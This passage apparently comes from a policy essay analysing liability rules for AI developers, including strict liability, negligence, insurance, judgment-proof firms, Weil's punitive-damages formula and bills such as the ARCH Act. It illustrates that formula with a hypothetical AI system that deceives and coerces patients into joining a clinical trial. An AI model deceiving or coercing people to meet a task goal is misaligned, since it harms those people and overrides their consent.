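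Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, adds that only strict liability rewards developers for finding new ways to make models safe. Suppose a developer could spend $10 million researching a monitoring method with an even chance of halving the $80 million of remaining harm. A strictly liable developer that planned to release the model would pay for the research, because the expected saving is $20 million. A developer that already met the negligence standard would save nothing, and might look careless if the method worked and the developer did not use it.

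But rivals can copy a successful safety method, and the developer that invented it gains nothing when it prevents harm from their models. Even strict liability therefore rewards safety research too little, and Weil recommends prizes, subsidies and direct public investment to make up the difference.

A tax could also correct the developer's incentives. Shavell notes that negligence combined with a tax on the activity would be efficient, and in the example an $80 million tax would stop the release. Weil prefers liability because the risk from a particular release is much harder to measure in advance than carbon dioxide emissions, and because AI harms should be easier to trace to those responsible than climate harms. Strict liability still requires a forecast, but it leaves that to the developer, which knows most about the model but may be too optimistic. A developer that estimated the remaining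 harm at $10 million would still release the model.

### When other people benefit

Now suppose the release would also bring $60 million of benefits that the developer isn't paid for. Some might go to patients whose doctors use the model, and some to customers who value it at more than they pay. Shavell gives the example of a railroad that can't charge each passenger what the trip is worth to them, so the town it serves may gain more than the railroad earns. The same is true of a developer that charges all its chatbot subscribers a single price.

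The release is now worth $50 million + $60 million − $80 million = $30 million to society. A strictly liable developer still expects to lose $30 million, so it holds the model back. This is Ramakrishnan's objection about benefits that developers can't charge for.

The result depends on what else the law does:

| | No outside benefits | $60m of outside benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the release to society | −$30m | +$30m |
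| Negligence, if the court reviews only the testing | Released | Released |
| Negligence, if the court also reviews the release accurately | Held back | Released |
| Strict liability | Held back | Held back |
| Strict liability with a subsidy equal to the outside benefits | Held back | Released |

Shavell favors the subsidy. In his example, each job by a blasting firm causes $5,000 of harm and brings $1,000 of benefits to outsiders, so the firm should pay a net $4,000. It pays $1,000 too much under strict liability and $4,000 too little under negligence. For the AI release, the developer should pay a net $20 million. It pays $60 million too much under strict liability and $20 million too little under negligence. Without a subsidy, either rule can be closer to the right amount.

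Weil also proposes subsidizing the benefits directly, and notes that Congress has already allocated billions of dollars to such subsidies. He argues that sparing developers the cost of their risks makes sense only if liability would reduce outside benefits by more than it reduces outside harm, and if there is no more precise way to reward the benefits. This comparison leaves out the developer's own profit. In the example, strict liability prevents $80 million of harm and sacrifices only $60 million of outside benefits, but it also eliminates $50 million of profit, leaving society $30 million worse off.

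A negligence rule could give the right result in both cases if courts reviewed the decision to release the model, which Ramakrishnan thinks they can do. If there are no outside benefits, withholding the model would give up $50 million to prevent $80 million of harm, so releasing it is negligent. Withholding it would give up $110 million once the outside benefits are included, so releasing it is reasonable. But the jury would have to estimate the profit, the outside benefits and the harm. Under strict liability with a subsidy, the government would have to estimate only the outside benefits, because the developer would weigh its own profit against the harm.

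Another reason a subsidy would fail, Ramakrishnan argues, is that developers also decide what a model will do for each user. Suppose a thousand people ask for a program that finds weaknesses in a computer network. Each answer earns the developer $1 and brings $9 of benefits to others. One of the thousand users will cause $5,000 of damage with the program, or $5 per answer on average. Each answer is worth a net $5 to society, but a strictly liable developer loses $4 on it and will make the model refuse. A large general grant would not change that, because the developer would keep the grant even if the model refused and would still lose money on each answer. Only a payment tied to this kind of answer would help, and Ramakrishnan doubts that a legislature would or should create such a detailed scheme.

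He is right about general grants, but developers have options other than refusing. Weil expects liability mainly to encourage safety measures if developers can reduce risk without losing much of the benefit. If identity checks cost 25 cents per request and prevented 90 percent of the misuse, expected damages would fall to 50 cents and the developer would again earn 25 cents per answer. The strength of Ramakrishnan's objection therefore depends on how well developers can tell dangerous users from ordinary ones.

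Liability may also influence which customers a developer serves. Ramakrishnan expects consumer chatbots to attract more claims than equally profitable services for businesses, because some consumers have mental health problems. A strictly liable developer might leave the consumer market even if its chatbot did more good than harm. He also thinks liability has probably driven some vaccines off the market or reduced their supply, and he quotes research crediting legal protection for manufacturers with reviving the vaccine business. Vaccines suit his argument unusually well because they can protect people who never take them.

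The effect on incentives also depends on the rule's scope. A rule limited to physical harm from a few very dangerous capabilities would leave most of a chatbot's answers under negligence law. But Aguirre's proposal covers systems that are general, capable and autonomous, and general-purpose systems are the most likely to benefit people who don't pay for them.

### Looking for risks and leaving evidence

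Testing can reveal a fault in time to fix it, but it also creates records that a plaintiff can use. Liability can therefore make a developer more or less willing to look for risks.

A test that careful developers do not yet run might cost $2 million and have a 25 percent chance of revealing a fault that would cause $40 million of expected harm. Fixing the fault would cost $4 million. Under strict liability, the test would save the developer an average of 0.25 × ($40 million − $4 million) = $9 million, well above its $2 million cost. Under negligence, a developer that already follows accepted practice would probably not have to pay for that harm, so the test would only add to its costs. If the developer ran the test, found the fault and released the model anyway, its records would be evidence that it knew of the danger.

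Negligence works better than strict liability for tests that courts already expect, because the developer has to run them and keep records to prove that it did. Under strict liability, such records are no defense to the claim itself, so the developer has less reason to document for outsiders how careful it was.

Ramakrishnan warns that under strict liability, developers would still fear creating records that could be used against them. Evidence that a developer knew of a danger could still lead to punitive damages or a larger award for pain and suffering. A legislature could abolish both, but he considers that a serious drawback because ordinary damages alone may not make firms careful enough.

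Strict liability also makes evidence of causation more costly to the developer, because a victim who has that evidence has little else to prove. Suppose an agent causes a $10 million loss, and the victim has a 90 percent chance of proving that the model caused it with detailed logs, but a 20 percent chance without them. Under strict liability, keeping the logs raises the developer's expected payment from $2 million to $9 million. Under negligence, the victim must also prove carelessness. If a victim who has proved causation has a 30 percent chance of doing so, the logs raise the expected payment from $600,000 to $2.7 million. Not having logs therefore saves the developer an expected $7 million under strict liability, compared with $2.1 million under negligence.

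Ramakrishnan applies this point to the choice between hosted access, which can leave a log, and open-weight release, which leaves none with the developer. Suppose the developer expects $10 million of harm from hosted access and $30 million from open release, and victims can trace the model 90 percent of the time with hosted access and 20 percent with open release. A strictly liable developer would expect to pay $9 million for hosted access but only $6 million for open release, which does three times the harm. Under negligence the developer has a similar incentive, but must also consider the risk that a court would find the open release careless.

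A strictly liable developer has good reason to study an accident privately, since it will pay for the next one, but victims may learn from a public report whom to sue. Under negligence, the report could also help later plaintiffs prove that the developer should have foreseen a similar accident. Ramakrishnan concludes that each standard is worse than the other in one respect, and that any duty to compensate victims will discourage some investigation and disclosure. He finds this especially worrying in AI because the public depends on developers to discover the risks.

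He suggests that legislatures could make a developer that caused harm pay extra damages if it had failed to investigate or disclose the harm, or had not hired independent investigators. After a catastrophe, the company's officers and directors could be personally liable for not having hired them. In the example with the logs, a strictly liable developer saves $7 million by not keeping them, and victims still win 20 percent of the time, so the extra damages in those cases would have to exceed $35 million to remove the incentive. A court could instead presume causation when the developer has no logs, much as courts presume a defect under the new European directive when a manufacturer withholds evidence.

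Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability law would be enough. He wants the law to require developers to investigate risks in advance, and to give independent experts or officials the power to check that they do. Regulators can already require tests or recalls of chemicals, cars and other dangerous products. Under negligence, a requirement to investigate would help most with hazards that careful firms don't yet look for, while under strict liability its main benefit would be the records that victims need.

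### How shared liability changes care

When several firms share a loss, each may spend too little on preventing it. The liability standard also matters, and *Sharing Damages Among Multiple Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1989) separately examines how damages are divided under negligence and under strict liability.

Suppose a developer and the firm that adapts its model would each bear half of the damages from a flood. The developer can take a precaution that costs $6 million and reduces the expected harm from $40 million to $30 million, so society would gain $4 million. Under strict liability, the developer skips the precaution because it would save only $5 million, half of the reduction in harm. Under negligence with accurate courts, skipping it would make the developer careless, and the developer would owe the whole $40 million if the adapting firm had been careful. The developer therefore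 takes the precaution.

Strict liability can therefore weaken care when firms share the damages in fixed proportions. Joint and several liability does not change this if both firms can pay, because contribution leaves each firm bearing half. If the adapting firm has no money, joint and several liability makes the developer bear the entire loss. The precaution then saves the developer $10 million, so the developer takes it. Under several liability, the developer would still owe only half and would skip the precaution. Kornhauser and Revesz (2000), in *Joint Tortfeasors*, likewise conclude that neither rule always deters better and that the result depends on how much the defendants can pay.

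Courts can reduce the dilution by basing each firm's share on its conduct. Suppose skipping the precaution would raise the developer's share from 50 to 60 percent. Skipping it would then cost the developer $24 million, while taking it would cost $21 million ($6 million for the precaution plus half of the $30 million of harm), so the developer would take it. This brings back the argument about reasonable care that strict liability was meant to avoid, but the firms can have it among themselves after the householders have been paid.

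The firms could also solve the problem by contract. The precaution would save the adapting firm $5 million, so it could pay the developer $2 million to take it, and both would gain. Such a contract is possible when the developer hosts the model or licenses it directly, but rarely after an open-weight release.

Joint and several liability also gives a developer a reason to supervise its partners. *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* notes that the rule can make one wrongdoer the insurer of another, and insurers try to limit what they may have to pay. A developer might require proof of insurance, inspect a customer's safeguards, or refuse to let its AI agent control live equipment. Under several liability, the developer would care much less about a customer that couldn't pay, because the victims would bear that customer's share.

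The same incentive can lead a developer to refuse useful partners. Suppose a start-up with no assets would pay a developer $1 million in fees and earn $2 million for itself, while creating $1.5 million of expected harm. If the two would share responsibility equally, the developer gains $250,000 under several liability. Under joint and several liability, it bears the full $1.5 million and loses $500,000, so it may refuse the start-up even though the deal has a net value to society of $1.5 million. The developer could instead raise its fee by $750,000, which would leave both firms better off than having no deal. But if it can't easily tell careful start-ups from careless ones, it might refuse both.

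### Evidence from toxic spills

American hazardous-waste law provides some evidence on whether strict liability changes what firms do. In different years, many states switched from negligence to strict liability in their own versions of Superfund, the federal cleanup program. *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management* (Austin and Alberini 1998) uses those differences to study how often chemicals used in manufacturing spilled under each rule, adjusting for how much manufacturing each state had.

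Comparing spills in strict liability states and negligence states could be misleading if states with more spills are more likely to adopt strict liability. Suppose states with 100 spills a year adopt it and reduce them to 80, while states with 50 keep negligence. The strict liability states still have more spills, even though the rule prevented a fifth of theirs. In *On and Off the Liability Bandwagon*, Alberini and Austin (1997) therefore studied why states switched, using data on their industries, environmental programs, wealth, education and politics.

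Alberini and Austin (2002), in *Accidents waiting to happen*, found that strict liability reduced both the frequency and the severity of pollution releases, with effects that varied by firm size. The result depends on the statistical method. In an earlier version of the study, they tried several methods and found that strict liability made spills less serious only when they explicitly modeled each state's choice of rule. The finding supports the claim that strict liability deters accidents, but its reliability depends on their account of why states changed their laws.

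They also found signs that firms commonly responded to strict liability by moving risky production into smaller companies, which have less to lose in a lawsuit.

The general lesson about deterrence probably applies to AI agents that cause frequent, traceable accidents, such as damage to industrial equipment, but there is less reason to think it applies to catastrophes. Chemical spills are common enough to count and compare across states, and firms know from long experience what prevents them. A developer judging whether its model might help someone make a biological weapon has no similar record to learn from.

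The shift to smaller companies may be the more useful finding for AI. If only deployers were liable, a developer could license its riskiest agents to a company with few assets and collect the fees while that company took the legal risk. Joint and several liability would make this much less attractive, provided the developer was also liable for supplying the agent.

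## Losses larger than the defendant can pay

Even strict liability deters a developer only up to the amount it can lose. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion plans a release with a 1 percent chance of causing a $100 billion loss, and a precaution would cut that chance to 0.5 percent. The precaution would prevent $500 million of expected harm (0.005 × $100 billion). But the developer can pay at most $10 billion, so the precaution would save its owners only $50 million in expected liability (0.005 × $10 billion). They will skip it if it costs $200 million.

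Lawyers call a defendant that can't pay the full damages judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) describes an electric company with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Because the company ignores most of the possible harm, it may build the plant when it shouldn't and then spend too little on running it safely. The AI developer has the same two incentives. Its release creates $1 billion of expected harm, but its owners expect to pay only $100 million, so they will go ahead if the release earns them $150 million.

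A developer's owners may lose more from a ruinous judgment than victims can collect, because much of the company's market value may rest on expected future profits. The judgment would destroy that value without turning it into money for anyone. A highly valued developer may therefore be more careful than its bank balance suggests and still leave most of its victims unpaid.

In the AXRP interview, Weil uses the term "practically non-compensable" for human extinction, disasters that stop the courts from working, and losses too large for a company and its insurers to pay. Nobody could sue after either of the first two, so liability can influence those risks only if the developer pays for them beforehand.

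### Strict liability and negligence near bankruptcy

Shavell found that the judgment-proof problem is less severe under negligence, because taking care frees a firm from liability altogether. Ramakrishnan uses this point against strict liability for AI. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion of damage, and three safety programs it could adopt. The table adds the option of doing nothing:

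| Safety program | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Program cost plus expected harm | Developer's cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4,000m | $100m |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2,010m | $60m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1,050m | $75m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $400m | $205m |

The comprehensive program is best for society, but a strictly liable developer chooses the basic one. Under negligence, if courts accept the comprehensive program as reasonable care, a developer that adopts it pays $50 million for the program and owes nothing after an accident. The developer therefore adopts it, because the basic program plus the expected liability would cost more.

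Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would also give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive program, but his own figures don't support this. If courts require that program, as the Hand formula implies, the developer can spend $200 million to comply, or it can choose the basic program at an expected cost of $60 million and go bankrupt if the worst happens. It would choose the basic program. Courts would get more safety by requiring only the advanced program, because the developer would then adopt it. But if victims could prove carelessness less than 80 percent of the time, the basic program would be cheaper even under that standard, and negligence would lose its advantage.

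Ramakrishnan also expects strict liability to give lawyers and compliance staff less influence over releases. Under negligence, a company's lawyers can tell its leaders that better testing might save the company after a disaster, but they can't say this under strict liability.

### Bringing in a richer partner

Joint and several liability can put more money at stake. Suppose the developer in the opening example ran the model together with a cloud company that has $40 billion, and a court would hold both strictly liable for the $100 billion loss. The precaution would then be worth $250 million to the two companies combined, so they would have reason to spend $200 million on it. The cloud company would have to pay most of that, since it has most of the money to lose. After an accident, victims could collect $50 billion instead of $10 billion.

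The improvement becomes proportionally smaller as the possible loss grows. If the accident would cost $1 trillion, the precaution would be worth $5 billion to society but still $250 million to the two companies. Weil estimates that joint and several liability raises the largest sum victims could practically collect by less than a factor of ten. Reallocating an insolvent firm's share among the others doesn't increase what victims can collect once those firms are insolvent too.

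### Companies that keep their assets out of reach

A company can also arrange its business so that victims have little to collect. In 1973 Allied Chemical transferred production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company that two former Allied employees owned and ran. Allied supplied the raw materials and bought the pesticide. Both companies illegally discharged Kepone into the James River. The Environmental Protection Agency decided in 1975 that the plant had to be dismantled, and fined Life Sciences $3.8 million. Life Sciences never paid the fine, and by then it was worth $32, according to Alberini and Austin.

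Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for this behavior in industries with hazards that cause disease many years after exposure, which gives a small company time to close before anyone sues. Using data on small firms that entered US industries between 1967 and 1980, they found that greater liability risk was associated with more small firms entering hazardous industries. They concluded that large firms may have been shedding dangerous work to protect their assets.

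An increase in the number of small firms does not prove that anyone was avoiding liability, however. Hamilton (1998), in *Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules*, shows that stricter liability can attract new firms even if every firm can pay in full. If liability raises the cost of producing one more unit by more than it raises the average cost, each existing firm does best by producing less. If these firms shrink enough, new ones can enter profitably. Alberini and Austin later suggested that small firms may have specialized in riskier processes under strict liability without necessarily becoming more numerous.

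A change in the law that affected only some factories provides better evidence. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the US Supreme Court narrowed the rules on when a parent company must pay to clean up an insolvent subsidiary's site. A parent is liable as the site's operator only if it ran the facility directly, not merely because it controlled the subsidiary. Some federal appeals courts already took this narrow view, so the ruling changed little for factories in their regions.

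*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compared the two groups of factories, using data on 6,953 parent companies. In the five years after the ruling, factories whose parents had gained protection increased their toxic ground pollution by 5 to 9 percent relative to the others. They also cut pollution-reducing changes to their production processes by 15 to 17 percent. Output and employment hardly changed, so the extra pollution apparently came from weaker prevention, not higher production. The effects were strongest among the subsidiaries least able to pay.

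Like the studies of chemical spills, this study concerns frequent harm rather than rare catastrophes. But given its findings, companies probably spend less on safety when an insolvent subsidiary can take on the liability, and an AI developer could also set up such a subsidiary.

### Parent companies and executives

A legislature could close that route by making parent companies liable for their AI subsidiaries. Courts sometimes do this already, by "piercing the corporate veil." Shavell notes that extending liability to another party reduces risk to the degree that the party has assets at stake and can control the subsidiary's conduct. A parent that approves every release meets both conditions. A pension fund with 2 percent of the shares has assets but no control, and making it liable would mainly discourage investment.

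Personal liability for executives would add almost nothing to what victims of a $100 billion loss could collect. It might still change decisions, because the person approving a release would be risking their own money. But executives are judgment-proof too, and one with $50 million at stake would value the precaution in the opening example at only $250,000. A bonus for launching on time could easily be larger, so pay may matter as much as liability. Akey and Appel found that the rise in pollution came from companies whose executives' pay rewarded volatility the most.

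Criminal penalties can deter people whose assets are too small for damages to matter. Shavell lists imprisonment as a possible remedy for this reason, though he notes that it is costly for society. Imprisonment would also be hard to defend under a strict liability standard, because it could punish an executive who took every reasonable precaution.

### Compulsory insurance

A developer that must buy insurance pays for part of a large loss in advance. Weil's framework, outlined in Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), combines strict liability with insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. The amount required for training would depend on the capabilities the developer expected, and the amount required for deployment would depend on the capabilities measured in tests. For example, a legislature might require $100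 million of cover for an ordinary chatbot and $10 billion for an agent that can attack power grids. A developer that couldn't find an affordable policy would not be allowed to proceed, so a more cautious company, the insurer, would have a say in whether the model is trained or deployed.

In the opening example, $10 billion of cover would cost about $100 million at a fair price, and taking the precaution would halve the premium. The developer would save $50 million on insurance and also reduce the risk to its own assets, so the precaution would be worth about $100 million to it. That is twice what it was worth without insurance, but still less than the $200 million cost. If insurers offered cover for the full $100 billion loss, buying it would give the developer the right incentive.

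The calculation also assumes that the insurer can tell whether the developer has taken the precaution. Shavell (2005) shows in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that insurance generally makes policyholders less careful if the insurer can't observe how careful they are. The developer pays the same premium whether it is careful or not, and the insurer pays for some or all of the harm. An insurer can verify that a model passed a standard test but will struggle to judge how seriously engineers investigated a strange result.

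Shavell finds that requiring a minimum level of assets may be better when insurers can't observe how much care a developer takes, because it leaves the developer's own money at risk. But this requirement would exclude some small developers whose models would do more good than harm, and it would favor the few companies that already dominate frontier AI.

### What insurers can cover

Private insurance is far too small for the worst losses. Weil said in the 2024 interview that policies usually covered at most about $10 billion, although his paper had used $1 trillion as the limit of what was insurable. He wants courts to start with a low limit and raise it for a developer that proves it can buy more cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) predicts that catastrophes costing in the low tens of billions of dollars will strain the private market without exceeding its capacity. It considers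 larger losses, such as those from the collapse of critical infrastructure, nearly uninsurable. It also expects insurers to have lasting difficulty pricing criminal misuse, as they have with cyberattacks.

Losses from frontier AI are hard to insure for reasons besides their size. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) adapts a list of conditions for insurability that economists have used since the 1980s. Among other things, losses should be random, insurers should be able to estimate their likelihood and severity, and the largest possible loss should have a limit. Frontier AI meets these conditions poorly because new models have no long claims history, and a fault in one widely used model could injure thousands of customers' neighbors in the same week.

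*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* distinguishes existing policies that expressly cover AI risks, policies that exclude them, and policies with "silent" exposures, which neither include nor exclude AI. With a silent exposure, the insurer may have to pay for a risk it never priced. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI loss that have occurred so far. That would help the householders in the $10 million flood, but it offers little reassurance about a $100 billion loss. Insurers that discover a large silent exposure can also exclude it at renewal.

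### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil has a further proposal for losses that nobody can insure. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, he argues that developers can be accountable for such losses only indirectly, through punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have gone much worse. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives his formula for the punitive damages, S, that one plaintiff would receive:

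S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected harm from the developer's conduct for which no court could collect damages. CP is the plaintiff's own compensable harm, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. EP measures how closely the plaintiff's kind of injury is tied to the larger danger. It equals 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the danger. EA is the average of that measure across all compensable harm.

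In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and some of them fall ill. Suppose the deceived patients suffer $10 million of harm, while other patients suffer $40 million from ordinary dosing mistakes. The jury finds that releasing the system also created a 1 percent chance of a $100 billion catastrophe, so N is $1 billion if none of that loss would be collectible. Preventing the deception would reduce the larger danger proportionately, so EP is 1 for the deceived patients. EP is only 0.25 for the dosing mistakes. The average EP, weighted by harm, is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4.

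- Deceived patients: $1 billion × (10 ÷ 50) × (1 ÷ 0.4) = $500 million
- Patients given wrong doses: $1 billion × (40 ÷ 50) × (0.25 ÷ 0.4) = $500 million

The developer pays $1 billion in all, which equals the expected cost of the catastrophe. The deceived patients receive far more per dollar of harm because their injuries are stronger evidence of the danger.

The example assumes that the smaller accidents were certain to happen. If they had only a one in ten chance, the *expected* compensable harm would be $5 million instead of $50 million, and the formula would produce punitive damages of $10 billion, which is everything the developer in the opening example owns. If the chance were one in a hundred, the award would be $100 billion, as uncollectible as damages for the catastrophe itself. In a blog post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that liability works poorly for uninsurable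 risks when warning shots are unlikely.

Juries would also have to estimate N. Weil suggests that experts could test, for each route to catastrophe, whether the model could take it and how likely it would be to do so. Adding up the expected harm from those routes would give a minimum figure. He thinks juries can make large errors without undermining the incentive, provided the errors aren't biased in one direction. But if the two sides' experts estimated one in a hundred and one in ten million, as in the earlier example, N would be $1 billion by one estimate and $10,000 by the other.

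Another objection is that developers would suppress the warning signs and leave the danger in place. The formula partly guards against this. If the developer in the clinical trial case cut the compensable harm from $50 million to $5 million without reducing the larger danger, it would save $45 million in ordinary damages but still owe $1 billion in punitive damages, divided among fewer patients. Weil concedes that liability could give companies a strong incentive to eliminate warning signs without doing much about the catastrophic risk, so he would give heavy weight to how closely each injury is tied to the danger. None of this helps if the developer prevents every compensable injury, because then nobody can sue.

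Existing American law is another obstacle. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, so a careful developer would not have to pay them even if it were strictly liable. The Constitution's guarantee of due process also limits their size. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensatory damages would rarely be constitutional. In the clinical trial case, the ratio is 50 to 1 for the deceived patients and 12.5 to 1 for the others. The Court has been willing to consider harm that a plaintiff narrowly escaped, but Weil's formula counts harm that might have happened to everyone else. A legislature could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness but not the constitutional limit.

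### The nuclear alternative

Nuclear power raised the same problem in the 1950s, when a single accident could have ruined any company involved. The insurance then available was not enough to reassure private companies, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026). The US Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Plant operators buy private insurance that also covers their suppliers, an arrangement known as channeling, so the cost of an accident falls on the operator even if a supplier caused it. If the damage exceeds this insurance, the operators of other reactors contribute to a second layer. The act caps liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025).

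The Paris Convention, a treaty mainly among European countries, also combines several layers of funding. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* lists minimums of €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from national insurance and €300 million backed jointly by the member states. These total €1.5 billion, or 1.5 percent of a €100 billion loss.

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) argues from the nuclear precedent that frontier developers should bear strict, exclusive but limited liability for catastrophic AI accidents, and should have to insure against it. Exclusive liability is the opposite of joint and several liability, because victims could sue only the developer. They would know whom to sue, and only the developer, rather than every firm in the chain, would buy insurance. But a water company that connected an agent to live valves would have less reason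 to be careful if the developer always paid. The shared second layer would give developers a reason to watch one another's safety, much as Friedman's proposal for collective liability would.

AI differs from nuclear power in ways that make the design harder to copy. A country knows where its reactors are and who runs them, whereas a developer that publishes a model's weights may not know who is using them. A reactor accident is also easy to recognize, but *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* warns that the parties may dispute what counts as an "AI incident" and how much cover each kind should have. For example, a cyberattack in which an AI model wrote a third of the code would be hard to classify.

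The main economic objection to a cap is that it subsidizes dangerous activity. For a developer worth $200 billion, which could pay the whole $100 billion loss, a $20 billion cap would reduce the value of the precaution in the opening example from $500 million to $100 million. If the accident happened, the public would bear the other $80 billion. But for a developer worth $10 billion, bankruptcy already limits liability to $10 billion. If that developer had to insure its liability up to the $20 billion cap, and the insurer could observe its care, the precaution would be worth $100 million to it instead of $50 million.

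A government could remove the subsidy by charging developers for the risk above the cap. In the example, the fair charge would be $800 million, or $400 million if the developer took the precaution. The precaution would then save the developer $400 million on the charge and $100 million on insurance, which together equal its full value of $500 million. But the charge would be a tax on risk, so officials would have to estimate the danger of each release in advance.

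## How proposals and bills would write the rule

A statute that makes AI developers strictly liable has to define the systems it covers, the harm that triggers it, the firms that pay and any defenses. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* limits its rule mainly by the type of system. Developers would pay for harm of any size, but only if the system was all three of autonomous, general and highly capable. The Future of Life Institute's model bill for state legislatures, the AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act (ARCH Act), covers more types of system but only catastrophic harm.

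The householders in the original flood example could use Aguirre's rule if the agent had all three properties. The ARCH Act would not cover them, because the $10 million of damage to their street is below the Act's $1 billion threshold for property damage.

### Which systems

Aguirre defines a system as highly autonomous if it can carry out many-step tasks without much human oversight, highly general if it can do many things it was not specifically trained to do, and highly capable if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. If a system lacks even one of these properties, its developer can return to ordinary fault-based liability. A self-driving car would qualify because it is narrow. So would an expert system that only answers questions, unless a modest change could turn it into an agent.

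To claim the exemption, the developer would have to prepare a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, for an agency or accredited auditor to approve. The developer could also argue that a system with all three properties is controllable enough for the expected harm to be negligible. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has the test results, before anyone is hurt. But someone would have to set up a body able to judge safety cases, which weakens Aguirre's claim that lawmakers could enact liability much faster than regulation.

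Aguirre hoped that companies facing this much liability would not build systems with all three properties until they could control them. In 2025 he gave GPT-4 as an example of a system that was general but neither autonomous nor expert. The leading agents of late 2026 work through long tasks in many fields and match experts in some, so they probably have all three properties, and his rule might now cover the industry's main products.

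The ARCH Act does not require autonomy. Its "frontier AI model" must be able to work in at least two areas of human thinking, such as language and planning, and to cause catastrophic harm. A chatbot that only answers questions would be covered if it could help someone make a biological weapon. After a catastrophe, a plaintiff could easily prove that the model was capable of causing one, but a developer deciding beforehand whether to buy insurance would have to guess whether its model was.

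The bill also tries to exclude models built for a single task in a constrained setting. It provides that such a model is not a "high-capability AI model", but it uses that term repeatedly without defining it, so a legislature would have to fix the wording.

### The compute threshold

The ARCH Act applies only to firms that have conducted or directed a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. The number is in brackets so that each legislature can choose its own. A firm can calculate the number of operations in a training run in advance, but it may not know what a model can do until long after training.

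A threshold of 10²⁶ training operations already looks too high. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer operations than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

The bill may still cover Anthropic, because the threshold applies to the firm and not to each model. Suppose one firm trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and later a better one with 6 × 10²⁵. The bill covers both models, since the first run made the firm a frontier developer. A rival that builds an equally capable model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, and never does a larger run, is not strictly liable under the bill, even though it creates the same danger.

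Better training methods will widen the gap. Aguirre cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 1.6 × 10²⁵ in two years. The bill also does not say whether a firm that trains a small model on a larger model's output must count the computing power that went into the larger one, though Aguirre would count it.

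Aguirre's own proposal has a similar weakness. He would cap training at 10²⁷ operations and exempt systems below a threshold at least ten times lower, or 10²⁶ at most. If lawmakers set it at 10²⁶, most of the 2026 Claude models would meet the training part of the exemption, however capable they were. The exemption would also limit how much computing power a developer uses to run the model, so a heavily used model might not qualify.

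A legislature could lower the computing-power threshold, but this would cover more small firms and older, weaker models. It could instead cover any firm that spends more than a certain amount on AI development, or rely on the bill's capability test alone. The best solution may be to use computing power only to decide which firms must test their models, and to base strict liability on the results. An agency or auditor would have to check the tests, and a model's abilities can still grow after release.

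### Which harms

The ARCH Act defines catastrophic harm as any of the following:

- the deaths of 100 or more people
- substantial physical injury or illness in 500 or more people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months

The bill counts deaths and injuries from a single disaster or from separate incidents that one developer's models cause over any twelve months. If a company's chatbots caused 100 users to kill themselves in separate incidents over a year, their families could apparently sue under the bill. For a service with 500 million users, that would be one death per five million. So the bill could affect ordinary chatbots, although its findings emphasize failures on a scale that no victim could absorb.

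These families would find their case hard to prove. The parents of one child would have to show that the company's models caused at least 99 other deaths, most of which would be known only to other families and the company. They might also have to wait to learn whether the total reached 100. The six-year limit gives them time, and the bill allows class actions, but a single family would still do better with a negligence claim if it could prove carelessness.

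The property threshold creates a sharp jump in liability. Under the bill, a careful developer owes nothing if a flood causes $990 million in damage, but owes the whole amount if the damage is $1.01 billion. The bill also gives the developer no incentive to take even a cheap precaution that would reduce the damage from $900 million to $500 million. A legislature could avoid the jump by making developers strictly liable only for the damage above $1 billion, but victims of the largest disasters would then need another claim for the first $1 billion.

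The infrastructure category has no numerical threshold and does not expressly require physical damage. If an agent shut down a region's water system without breaking anything, shops that had to close might be able to sue for lost sales. But the bill does not say which losses count, so a court might instead assume that the legislature wanted to keep the usual rule against recovering purely economic loss.

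Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358 of 2025 would have based strict liability on the model's behavior instead of the size of the loss. Developers of certain advanced models would have been strictly liable to non-users when a model did something that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a person did it, provided that no user or intermediary intended or could have anticipated the behavior. The legislature did not pass it that year. Under that rule, a court would judge how carefully the agent behaved rather than how carefully the developer tested it. If a water company's agent opened the wrong valves and flooded a street, the householders would have a good claim even against a careful developer, because a human engineer who did the same would probably be negligent. If the water company should have anticipated the mistake, the householders would have to sue the company instead.

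By mid-March 2025, legislators in ten states had filed eleven bills on AI liability, according to TCAI's *2025 AI Duty of Care & Liability Bills* (2025), a tracker from a group that supports such laws.

### Which firms

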